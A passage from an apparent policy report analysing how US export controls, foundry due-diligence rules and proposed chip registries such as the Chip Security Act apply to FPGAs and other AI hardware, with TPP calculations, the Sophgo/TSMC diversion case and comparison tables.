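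- **Bit length.** The multipliers in this AMD family accept one 27-bit number and one 18-bit number. BIS uses the longer input, which would raise the result at 300 MHz from 57 to 96, even for an owner who only ever multiplies 16-bit numbers.
- **Logic cells.** An engineer can also build multipliers out of ordinary logic cells, and their number depends on the design.

The logic cells cause the most trouble. Suppose a device has a million free cells and a unit for multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers takes up 100. The device could fit 10,000 such units, which at 300 MHz would add 48 to its TPP. A 4-bit unit is much smaller, because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. If it takes up 30 cells, about 33,000 units fit and add 80. These cell counts are invented, but shorter numbers do tend to give a higher TPP on reprogrammable logic, although very short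 numbers make training much harder.

BIS requires exporters to add up all the processing units on the chip, ignore any speed-up from skipping zeros, and use the highest result if the chip's design supports several bit lengths. The peak rate must be the "maximum value theoretically possible", which BIS assumes is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its published material.

Taken literally, the theoretical maximum for an FPGA would be the performance of the best circuit anyone could ever load onto it, which nobody can calculate with confidence. Using the manufacturer's claimed figure is far more practical because officials can look it up, but it also lets the manufacturer's marketing influence the legal classification. A company that wanted to keep a device below a threshold could publish results for a modest circuit, or no arithmetic rate at all, and BIS would then have to argue about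 what was theoretically possible.

The entry does not specify which circuit to assume, what clock speed to use for it, or what counts as a "digital processing unit" on an FPGA. That term could mean only the hardened multipliers and processors, or it could include units that exist only after someone has loaded a configuration file. The entry is probably best read as covering any circuit the device could reasonably hold, because BIS asks for a maximum and a classification based on the loaded file would stop being correct once the owner loaded another.

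These doubts make no practical difference for an ordinary FPGA. Even with 27-bit inputs and the larger allowance for logic cells, the U50's TPP would be about 176, roughly a ninth of the lowest threshold of 1,600. An FPGA would need a peak of 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second to reach that threshold.

Hybrid devices could get much closer to the 3A090 threshold. A datasheet can give the peak performance of the built-in AI processors in AMD's Versal AI Core series, just as it can for a GPU. If a device's built-in processors have a TPP of 1,500 and its reprogrammable part counts for 57, the total is 1,557 and the device is outside 3A090. If the reprogrammable part counts for 176, the total is 1,676 and the device could need a licence, depending on its density and on how the maker markets it. A rule for FPGAs would be most useful in such cases. BIS could count the hardened parts at their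 rated speed and add a fixed allowance for each logic cell. The result would be somewhat arbitrary, but every exporter would get the same result for the same device.

### CPUs that crossed the threshold

BIS has already had a similar problem with CPUs, according to CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. The 2023 list of chip types in 3A090 did not mention CPUs, though a separate, weaker control that BIS updated at the same time did. CSET infers that BIS either didn't mean to restrict CPUs under 3A090 or didn't expect them to become powerful enough to meet its thresholds for some years. But 3A090 applies to any chip that meets the thresholds, and designers had begun to add matrix-multiplication circuits to their CPUs.

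By then, CSET's researchers had checked more than 900 AI chip products, including FPGAs, against the rules. Among the CPUs, they found that Tesla's D1 and three models of Tachyum's Prodigy might need a full licence for China. Another 13, all Intel Xeon processors for data centres, appeared to qualify for a faster procedure. CSET knew of CPUs being used mainly to run finished models rather than train new ones, much like FPGAs today. BIS's February 2025 list still neither included general-purpose processors nor exempted them.

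To calculate the TPP of these CPUs, CSET needed their rate of AI arithmetic, which makers rarely publish. It worked out the rate by multiplying operations per core per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. CPUs have a normal clock speed and a higher "boost" speed, and BIS had not said which to use. CSET used the boost speed at which all cores can run together, where the maker gave one, and recommended that BIS set a standard.

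The same method works less well for an FPGA because two of the three factors depend on the user's circuit, whereas a CPU's boost speed is at least published. But BIS lists FPGAs by name, so if future models cross the threshold, the dispute will be about the calculation, not about whether BIS intended to cover them.

CSET also expected American companies to sell China versions of their CPUs with the matrix circuits disabled. Intel had done something similar in 2021, when it turned off one feature of its Alder Lake processors, first through microcode, a low-level form of software, and later by physically disconnecting it. For a hybrid FPGA such as AMD's Versal, permanently disconnecting half the AI processors would lower the TPP of the hardware itself, but if AMD only supplied design software that blocked their use, a buyer with other software might get the full performance back. BIS's demand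 for the theoretical maximum suggests that a software limit should not reduce the TPP, but the text of 3A090 does not address it.

### Licences for China since January 2026

Chips that fall under 3A090 can sometimes still be exported to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export Nvidia's H200, and chips of equal or lower performance, to China and Macau. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so any FPGA that crossed the 1,600 threshold in the near future would almost certainly be weak enough to qualify for this review.

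The conditions could still be hard to apply to an FPGA. Under the Federal Register (2026) text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States must also verify the chip's performance. The laboratory can test a GPU by running standard software and comparing the result with the datasheet, but to test an FPGA it would first have to choose or design a circuit, and a poor choice would make the device look weaker than it is.

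### The data-centre control of November 2026

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to single chips. The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 adds a limit based on how much computing power a data centre provides in total, and to whom. According to the National Law Review (2026), a new section of the export regulations, 744.24, requires a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or one of 22 listed countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit applies only to the computing power these companies can use, so a large data centre that rents them a small part of its capacity can stay below it.

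Several provisions make it harder to get around the limit. The limit applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains as separate sites that a network joins into a single pool. Indirect use counts too. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives the example of a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a company inside one. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must resolve this warning sign before shipping anything. Systems that only recommend products or content are excluded if the exporter reports them to BIS.

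Twelve million TPP corresponds to a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. A data centre that achieved 40 per cent of that peak could complete a training run the size of Llama 2 7B's in just over three days, and one of 10^25 operations in about thirteen months.

But the control applies only to chips under paragraphs a and b of 3A090, computers under a companion entry, 4A090, items under the related ".z" paragraphs, and associated software and technology. Any chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside 3A090, whatever its density. Suppose a data centre installs 10,001 FPGAs with a TPP of 1,200 each. Their combined TPP would be just above the rule's threshold of 12 million, but the supplier would not need a licence under section 744.24, because none of the devices is a covered item.

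The next table shows how many devices of each kind it takes to exceed the limit. The figures for Trainium2 and Ironwood use the peak 16-bit rates from Patel and Singh.

| Device | TPP | Under 3A090? | Devices needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Ironwood TPU | About 36,900 | Yes | About 330 |
| Nvidia H100 | About 16,000 | Yes | About 750 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 | About 10,700 | Yes | About 1,130 |
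| Gaming GPU just below the limit | 4,799 | No | 2,501 |
| FPGA in the example | 1,200 | No | 10,001 |
| AMD Alveo U50, multipliers only | About 57 | No | About 210,000 |

The FPGA with a TPP of 1,200 is hypothetical and would be about twenty times as powerful as a U50. Gaming GPUs would be an easier way to build up computing power outside the rules, as long as the exemption for chips not meant for data centres applied to them. A buyer would need a quarter as many devices and could use standard training software. The gap in the rules exists because a limit is applied to each chip before any computing power is added up, and reprogrammability doesn't contribute to it.

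It is less clear how the threshold applies to a data centre with both kinds of chip. Suppose the operator already rents those 10,001 FPGAs to a Chinese company and then orders a single H100 for the same customer. The H100's supplier needs a licence if all computing power counts towards the 12 million, but not if only covered chips count, because the H100 adds only about 16,000. The National Law Review's account describes the threshold and the list of covered goods separately and does not settle which reading is right. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could clarify this.

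The rule also differs from earlier controls in how it treats chips after delivery. If a data centre abroad has covered chips and later starts using them to provide the restricted access, the party responsible needs permission from BIS, even though the chips have not moved. Exporters must warn their customers about this requirement. The law now takes some account of diversion of use, at least where the new user is a company from a listed country.

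Section 744.24 does not limit remote use of FPGAs outside 3A090. An operator in Malaysia could reconfigure a large stock of them from video processing to AI and rent them to a Chinese company without triggering the section. The older entry, 3A001.a.7, might have required a licence to send the same devices to China because of their fast links, but it has no equivalent limit on remote use. Under both entries, loading a new configuration file does not change a device's classification.

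## How custom chips are tracked at the foundry

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its peak performance, which the designer normally reports and could misstate. For a custom chip, the foundry has other evidence, because the designer has to give it the complete layout, pay for masks and order wafers months before the first chip exists. Since January 2025, US rules have made use of the foundry's position by requiring it to presume that an advanced chip is an AI chip until certain evidence shows otherwise.

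### What a foundry can tell from a design

A layout file describes the shapes to print on each layer of a chip. The foundry checks that these shapes are within the limits of its process, such as the smallest gap allowed between two wires, then makes the masks and processes the wafers. Some foundries also package the finished dies. Others send the wafers to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), which cuts them into dies, packages the dies, sometimes with memory, and tests the packaged chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that US rules treat the two kinds of company separately and call the foundry a "front-end fabricator".

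A customer can't lie to the foundry about the manufacturing process or die size, because the foundry makes the chip. But the customer may be a front for somebody else, and the foundry has to rely on the customer to say what the chip will be used for.

A foundry often can't determine a chip's performance from its layout, for two reasons that the Bureau of Industry and Security gave in January 2025. Contracts can forbid the foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design file, and even a foundry that is free to analyse it may struggle to work out the performance. The layout of a large chip contains billions of shapes. To calculate the chip's TPP, an engineer would have to recognise which groups of transistors form multipliers, find out how many bits each one accepts and estimate the clock speed, which isn't in the layout and depends partly on the voltage and cooling in the finished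 product.

Packaging adds to the problem because the foundry may see only the individual dies. A customer could order modest dies from the foundry and then hire an OSAT to combine several of them into a package that exceeds the limits in 3A090.

BIS had tried to help foundries in October 2023 with a warning sign known as Red Flag 19. If a product had more than 50 billion transistors and included high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that most AI accelerators use, the foundry had to investigate before shipping it. The threshold was plausible, since Nvidia's A100, which just exceeds the TPP limit of 4,800, has about 54 billion transistors. But BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion could also reach the limits, and Red Flag 19 gave foundries no guidance on those.

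### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI accelerators, and found a die that TSMC had made. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo, which has links to the Bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain, denied ever having done business with Huawei.

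The US government responded within weeks, ordering TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced chips for AI. In January 2025 BIS added 16 entities, including Sophgo, to its Entity List. Fourteen of them were in China and two were in Singapore.

Outsiders have only estimates of the number of dies. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that government officials put the number at more than two million. A month later, Lennart Heim, then at the research institute RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Reuters reported around the same time that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

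Even by the lower estimate, orders placed under one company's name at one foundry apparently produced far more AI hardware than anyone could assemble from FPGAs. The Ascend 910B's peak is usually given as about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If each die delivers a third of that in practice, two million of them would match ten million FPGAs at the optimistic rate of 2 × 10^13 useful operations per second. Those FPGAs would cost $80 billion at the price of AMD's U280 card, about eight times the yearly sales of the whole FPGA industry. Some of the dies were presumably faulty, but that hardly affects the comparison.

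TSMC had the layout, the customer's name and the wafer count for each of these orders, but the discovery came from someone opening a finished product. Once investigators had a die to compare, TSMC could use these records to match it to a particular design and customer. No foundry could trace an FPGA found in the wrong place to a particular buyer this way, since thousands of buyers own identical ones.

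### How the presumption of January 2025 works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its foundry rule on 16 January 2025 and gave companies until 31 January to comply. In the preamble, BIS called the danger of designers misrepresenting their chips "not hypothetical", though it didn't name Sophgo. It had concluded that it needed measurements a foundry could verify. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can find out from the packaging company how many transistors are in the finished package.

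The rule applies to "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which are logic chips that a foundry makes at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or an OSAT exports such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in paragraph a of 3A090 and that it was designed or marketed for data centres. The second part matters because 3A090 exempts many weaker chips that were never meant for data centres. Even a chip for a phone or a car is therefore initially presumed to be controlled.

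An exporter can rebut the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer is on BIS's list of approved designers or counts as an "authorised" one. The foundry can then rely on the designer's own classification of the chip.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China), and attests that the package contains fewer transistors than the limit.
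3. An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

The limit for the second and third routes is 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

Nobody has to count actual transistors. The rule uses an "aggregated approximated transistor count", which the exporter calculates from the dies in the package:

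$$N_{\text{approx}} = \sum_j d_j \times A_j$$

*A_j* is the area of die *j*, and *d_j* is the number of transistors its manufacturing process can fit per unit of area. A foundry knows both numbers without opening the design file. Adding up all the dies also accounts for customers who order modest dies and combine them later. For example, two dies with 20 billion transistors each make a package with 40 billion.

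The formula usually overestimates the transistor count, because no real design packs transistors as tightly as the process allows. TSMC's 7 nm process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so the formula gives about 74 billion transistors, over a third more than the chip has. Overestimating makes a powerful chip less likely to fall below the limit, but it also puts some weaker chips above it.

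Newer processes are denser, so the same limit corresponds to a smaller piece of silicon. The densities in this table are rough public estimates.

| Process | Transistors per square millimetre | Area that reaches 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 30 million | 1,000 square millimetres |
| 7 nm | 90 million | 333 square millimetres |
| 3 nm | 200 million | 150 square millimetres |

A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so an ordinary single-die chip at 16 nm can't reach the transistor limit, but a fairly large laptop processor at 3 nm can because its transistors are packed more densely. The increases in the limit planned for 2027 and 2029 partly allow for rising density, but density can rise faster than the limit when a designer moves to a new process.

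The rule for rebutting the presumption determines only whose description of a chip a foundry may accept. It doesn't change the licence requirements for AI chips. Nvidia is an approved designer, but its H100 still needs a licence for China.

### Approved and authorised designers

The first list of approved designers has 33 names. It includes Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Broadcom and Marvell, as well as large technology companies that design chips for their own use, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It also includes defence companies and Block, a payments company that has designed Bitcoin-mining chips. A separate list names 24 packaging companies, including TSMC and Samsung.

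A committee of several government agencies decides who belongs on either list. It considers a company's record on export controls, its history of buying advanced chips, its ability to prevent misuse and any doubts about its ownership. Only companies that already do such work, or have credible plans to, can apply. BIS excludes companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, because it thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false information. A rejected applicant faces no new licence requirement and can apply again.

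Authorised status was meant to let business continue while BIS vetted other designers. At first, a designer qualified automatically if it met three conditions. It had to be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which cover members of the main export-control agreements and close US partners. It could have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and it had to agree to give the foundry information that the foundry would pass on to BIS. From 13 April 2026, a designer would also need to have applied for approved status, and its authorised status would end 180 days after that application.

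The two kinds of status lead to very different paperwork. For an authorised designer, the foundry must complete a questionnaire on whether the company is genuine, whether it or any other party to the sale appears on a US government blacklist, and whether anything about the order looks odd. Warning signs include a freight forwarder named as the final destination and a buyer who seems to be paying too much. If the answer to any question is an unexplained "yes", the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

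Foundries also report to BIS every quarter on the presumed or actual AI chips they sell to authorised designers. Each report includes the designer's name, address and contact person, the questionnaire, the product names, the model numbers if known, and the quantities. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due a month later. BIS put this duty on foundries because very few of them can make these chips, while there are many designers.

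These reports resemble entries in a chip registry, but they leave out most AI chips because foundries don't have to file them for approved designers. DIGITIMES forecasts that Nvidia, Google and Amazon will account for about three quarters of all high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, and all three (Google through its parent, Alphabet) were on the first approved list. BIS can impose reporting on approved companies if it becomes worried about them. Otherwise the system collects most about small and unfamiliar designers, which makes sense for catching another case like Sophgo's, but a government could not use it to work out how much computing power exists.

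### The extension of April 2026

Six days before the 13 April deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process the applications (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). A designer that applies on the last day could keep its authorised status until 29 June 2027.

The same document estimates that the extra months mean 75 more requests for an opinion and 20 more approved designers. It allows 38 hours of work for all 75 requests, or about half an hour each. That looks optimistic for a company that has to document its ownership, record-keeping and compliance procedures.

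If applications are backlogged, a designer could meet every condition, apply on time and still lose its status because the committee had not reached a decision within the 180-day limit. It could then rely on the transistor count only if its chip had few enough transistors and its location allowed it.

### What the November 2026 rule changed for foundries and packagers

The rule that introduced the data-centre control also tightened the foundry rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the new rule reduces "the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. The stated purpose is to let the US government oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

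According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foundry's or an OSAT's attestation to the transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised.

Other lawyers are more cautious about the extent of the change. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the routes as narrowed, not closed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the affected routes depend on where the designer is or where its parent is headquartered. If the routes are closed completely, the effect on Chinese designers is severe. They can't become approved or authorised, so every chip they order at 16 nm or below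 from a foundry subject to US rules would count as an AI chip, even a small one or one made for Bitcoin mining.

The November rule also adds a licence requirement to section 744.23 of the export regulations. As the National Law Review explains, a foundry or OSAT now needs a licence to send an advanced chip in 3A090.a to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. This probably fills a gap that the same rule created by formally withdrawing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. The January 2025 foundry rule had relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. Without a replacement, a foundry could have presumed that a chip was an AI chip and still shipped it to many countries without a licence.

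Packaging companies matter less under the new rule. An unknown designer in Singapore could previously use a packaging company's attestation to get an ordinary chip to market. Now the designer has to satisfy BIS directly, and the packaging company's transistor count may not help.

### Objections from industry

Designers in friendly countries outside the A:1 and A:5 groups may have the best grounds for complaint. Holland & Knight single out Israel, which has a large chip-design industry. An Israeli company can't qualify as authorised, so it faces immediate disruption unless it already has approved status. The rule took effect three days after BIS released it, which left no time to apply. The government probably avoided a long transition because a designer acting for a Chinese company could have used the notice to place orders early. But that is a weak reason for treating an established Israeli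 designer the same way, and BIS could have given such companies temporary status while it checked them.

South Korean companies worry about losing customers. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a news report, 이 (2026) describes the approved-OSAT route as a "fast track" for chips from designers in third countries and expects its reduction to hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms. Six Korean companies, including Samsung, were on the first approved list. According to the report, the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies elsewhere. Counting transistors can't detect a shell company. It can only show that a chip is too small to be a powerful accelerator, and a buyer could use many such chips.

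In its comments to BIS on the original rule, SIA (2025), the trade association of US chip companies, made the broader complaint that other governments had negotiated better market access for their own firms while the US government had negotiated none. Export rules do add to the cost of dealing with American suppliers, but the complaint is mainly about trade policy and gives little reason to think that vetting designers is the wrong way to prevent diversion.

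Companies that commented on the earlier controls had also asked how a foundry should confirm that a chip was below the limits. A fixed transistor count gives foundries a way to do this, and a foundry that follows the procedure knows its legal position. A more precise test would require foundries to examine their customers' designs, which those customers would probably like even less.

### Controls on masks

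The Commerce Control List includes the masks for some chips. Entry 3B001 covers masks designed for chips that 3A001 controls, along with certain advanced types of mask. Since 3A001 includes FPGAs with many connections or fast serial links, exporting the masks for those FPGAs can require a licence even before any devices have been made with them.

The control does little to help track chips, because masks are rarely shipped. The largest foundries make many of their own, and a mask set designed for one foundry's process won't work in another's without extensive redesign. A licence requirement could stop someone from moving production of a controlled chip to another country, but it would not reveal what an ordinary customer plans to do with the dies.

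### How the rule applies to FPGAs

The foundry rule treats an FPGA made at 16 nm or below like any other logic chip, with the same presumption and the same routes for its maker to rebut it. BIS does not need to know what circuit a customer will load, because the rule relies on the manufacturing process, the die area and who designed the chip. In this respect, the rule is easier to apply to FPGAs than TPP is.

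However, an FPGA's transistor count is a poor measure of its AI performance, because many of the transistors are in switches that perform no arithmetic. AMD's Virtex UltraScale+ VU19P, a 16 nm device from 2019, has 35 billion transistors across several dies in one package. Chip designers use it mainly to test ASIC circuits before paying for masks. It has 3,840 hardened multiplier blocks, fewer than the much smaller U50 card. At 300 MHz, with each block performing one 16-bit multiply-and-add per cycle, the blocks give a TPP of about 37.

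The VU19P falls well below the 3A090 threshold even when its logic cells are counted. It has about nine million of them. If an engineer could fill every one with 4-bit arithmetic, at an assumed 30 cells per unit, the cells would add about 720 TPP, for a total of roughly 760. That is less than half of 1,600, the lowest TPP at which 3A090 applies. The foundry rule would still presume that the device was an AI chip, and its transistor count could not be used to rebut the presumption. Intel's Stratix 10 GX 10M, with 43 billion transistors, would exceed even the limit of 40 billion planned for 2029.

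In practice these two devices cause no difficulty, because AMD and Intel are approved designers. A foundry can accept AMD's statement that the VU19P is outside 3A090. The mismatch would matter to a new company without approved status, which might design a large FPGA for testing other chips and be unable to use the transistor count. FPGAs with stacked memory in the package, like the one on AMD's U280 card, are at a further disadvantage because the higher limits of 2027 and 2029 don't apply to them.

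BIS did not name the other main American FPGA makers on its first list. Their positions differ:

| Company | Position when BIS published the first list | What affects its position now |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Approved | Owns the former Xilinx product lines |
| Intel | Approved | Sold a majority of Altera in September 2025 |
| Altera | Not named, but part of Intel | May no longer benefit from Intel's approval |
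| Lattice | Not named | Newer devices use 16 nm, but are small enough for the transistor count |
| Microchip | Not named | Its main FPGA family uses 28 nm, which is outside the rule |
| Achronix | Not named | Large 7 nm devices, so its status as a designer matters more |

BIS expected the April extension to add about 20 designers, so some of the last four may have gained approval since. They are US companies without a parent in a restricted country, so they could also qualify as authorised designers if they apply by 31 December 2026. Achronix probably has the most to lose if it is neither approved nor authorised. Its chips use an advanced process and compete partly on their speed at AI work, so the presumption is also more accurate for them than for Lattice's chips.

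BIS can't learn from any of this where FPGAs end up, because the foundry's records stop at the FPGA maker. If TSMC makes 200,000 devices for AMD, an approved designer, TSMC doesn't have to include them in a quarterly report, and the foundry rule doesn't cover AMD's sales of them.

The rule does not cover FPGAs still made with planar transistors on older processes, such as 28 nm. Much of the capacity that Lee, Kidd and Schneier expect China to add falls into this category. A Chinese FPGA made in a Chinese factory would also leave no record with a foundry that cooperates with Washington. The missing record matters little for overseeing large-scale AI training, but it matters more for weapons.

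### What foundry records reveal about each kind of chip

A foundry's evidence is most useful when each order is for one customer and one purpose. The table compares chips by this standard, assuming they are made on an advanced process by an honest foundry.

| Chip | What the foundry can establish | What its records leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's AI accelerator | The designer, the die and roughly how many exist | Which models the owner trains or runs |
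| An inference-only ASIC | The same | Whether the label is accurate and whether the chip could also train |
| A chip built for one model | The same, and each change of model needs new masks | Which model the wiring contains |
| A GPU | The designer and total output | Who buys each one and what it computes |
| An FPGA | The designer and total output | Who buys each one, which circuit they load and what it computes |

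GPUs and FPGAs look almost identical to the foundry, but its production totals give a much tighter upper limit on the computing power available for AI from GPUs than from FPGAs. This is because most FPGAs will never do AI work, and the useful performance of the rest depends on circuits that don't yet exist.

Custom chips are the easiest to track in this comparison, but the Sophgo case shows that tracking them is not fully reliable. The foundry presumably had the right figures for the process, the die and the number of wafers, but the ultimate recipient was hidden. BIS has since introduced checks on chip designers to address this problem. Those checks will work only as well as a foundry or a government committee can find out who really owns a company, which depends more on corporate registers and bank records than on data about the chips.

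## How a chip registry could treat reprogrammable hardware

A foundry's records end when it delivers finished chips to the company that ordered them. A cloud company that designs its own accelerator usually runs it too, so those records show roughly who holds the computing power. GPUs and FPGAs go on to other buyers, sometimes several in succession, so someone else would have to record where each one ends up. Researchers have proposed registries for this, and in December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law that would let the government keep one for exported AI chips. All of these proposals cover FPGAs only through a general definition, which excludes most FPGAs on sale.

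### What a registry would record

The simplest registry is a ledger of transfers. Sastry and colleagues suggest that producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer of an AI chip, so that auditors can detect diversion and determine who is liable. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to copy. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, a kind of fingerprint based on tiny differences between chips of the same design. On an FPGA, the identifier would have to come from the fixed silicon, because the owner can replace anything in the configuration file.

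Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that chip owners and data-centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and update the entry after a sale. Inspectors would visit the declared sites to count chips and check identifiers. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in under a year if they had the political will. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, draw on much of this work. They propose a global compute supply registry, identity checks on buyers and chain-of-custody records as part of a system for halting training runs above a set size.

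A registry has to be nearly complete if inspectors are going to rely on it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that they examine a random sample of an owner's chips for signs of a forbidden training run, while chip-producing countries monitor the supply chain so that nobody can build up a hidden stock. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips took part in the run, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is about

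$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If the run used 1 per cent of the listed chips, a random sample of 300 from the list has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the run used only unlisted chips, a larger sample doesn't help.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, is the closest thing to a chip registry in pending US legislation. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, Commerce could also record each exported chip's location and end user, and could require licence holders to supply the information. The record would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

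Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as forms the mechanism could take. For a location signal, a server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the device answering is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could have a different device answer in the chip's place.

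The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about possible diversion (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to introduce the requirement, but the committee's version allows a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the delay and to the use of "periodic" inspections, which might give an owner time to move chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise but makes a good point about advance notice.

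In June the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would have Commerce first assess which mechanisms could work. By November the Senate's defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the Act in the final package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

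In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had told him in technical discussions that they could do it, but they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Better evidence that tracking is feasible came in the week of the Senate approval. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced that week that customers outside the US that rent out computing power would have to run its Fleet Intelligence program, which can show US government auditors where the processors are.

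The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that location features could make the chips themselves less secure. If Congress extended the requirement to FPGAs, this risk would matter more for them than for most GPUs, because FPGAs are common in weapons and telephone networks. Many FPGAs are also in equipment that never connects to the internet, so they could not answer a location signal.

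### Which chips would count

| Proposal | Chips covered | Where this leaves FPGAs |
|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | High-end data-centre chips aimed at AI | Outside, except perhaps accelerator cards for servers |
| Shavit | Specialised accelerators with fast links between chips | Mostly outside, although many large FPGAs have fast links |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips that meet the US export-control criteria for AI chips | Inside only if powerful enough for 3A090 |
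| Al Ramiah and colleagues | "Advanced chips and specialized hardware" | Unclear |
| Chip Security Act | Exported products with certain classification numbers | Inside only if powerful enough for 3A090, and only once exported |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers products under export-control entries 3A090 and 3A001.z, two matching entries for computers, and any later entries that replace them. FPGAs with a TPP of 1,200 each would therefore be outside the Act, however many a buyer had.

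Shavit uses link speed to separate data-centre accelerators from gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. That works for GPUs, but it would be a poor test for FPGAs. The serial links of Intel's Stratix 10 GX 2800 are slightly faster in total than those of Nvidia's A100, but the FPGA has a small fraction of the A100's arithmetic speed. A registry based on link speed alone would include a lot of telecoms equipment.

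Al Ramiah and colleagues mention proposals to regulate clusters that can perform 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that limit at peak 16-bit rates would take about 100,000 H100s, 1.3 million FPGAs with a TPP of 1,200, or 28 million of AMD's U50 cards. With a limit that high, it hardly matters how a registry treats FPGAs.

The case for including reprogrammable chips in a registry is stronger in Scher and Thiergart's setting, where the party trying to cheat may be a state willing to spend billions of dollars. They want verification to raise the cost of cheating by several orders of magnitude. At the prices used earlier, switching from GPUs to FPGAs raises it only about ninefold. A state could afford 200,000 FPGAs, though it would struggle to find that many suitable ones.

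### Four owners

Suppose a government decided to register only the FPGAs that matter for AI training. The four owners below and their TPP figures are invented, except for the trading firm's 57, which is roughly the TPP of the multipliers on a U50 card.

| Owner | FPGAs | TPP of each | Combined TPP | H100s with the same TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical-device maker | 300 | 20 | 6,000 | Less than one |
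| Trading firm | 2,000 | 57 | 114,000 | 7 |
| Telecom operator | 50,000 | 40 | 2 million | 125 |
| AI developer | 20,000 | 1,200 | 24 million | 1,500 |

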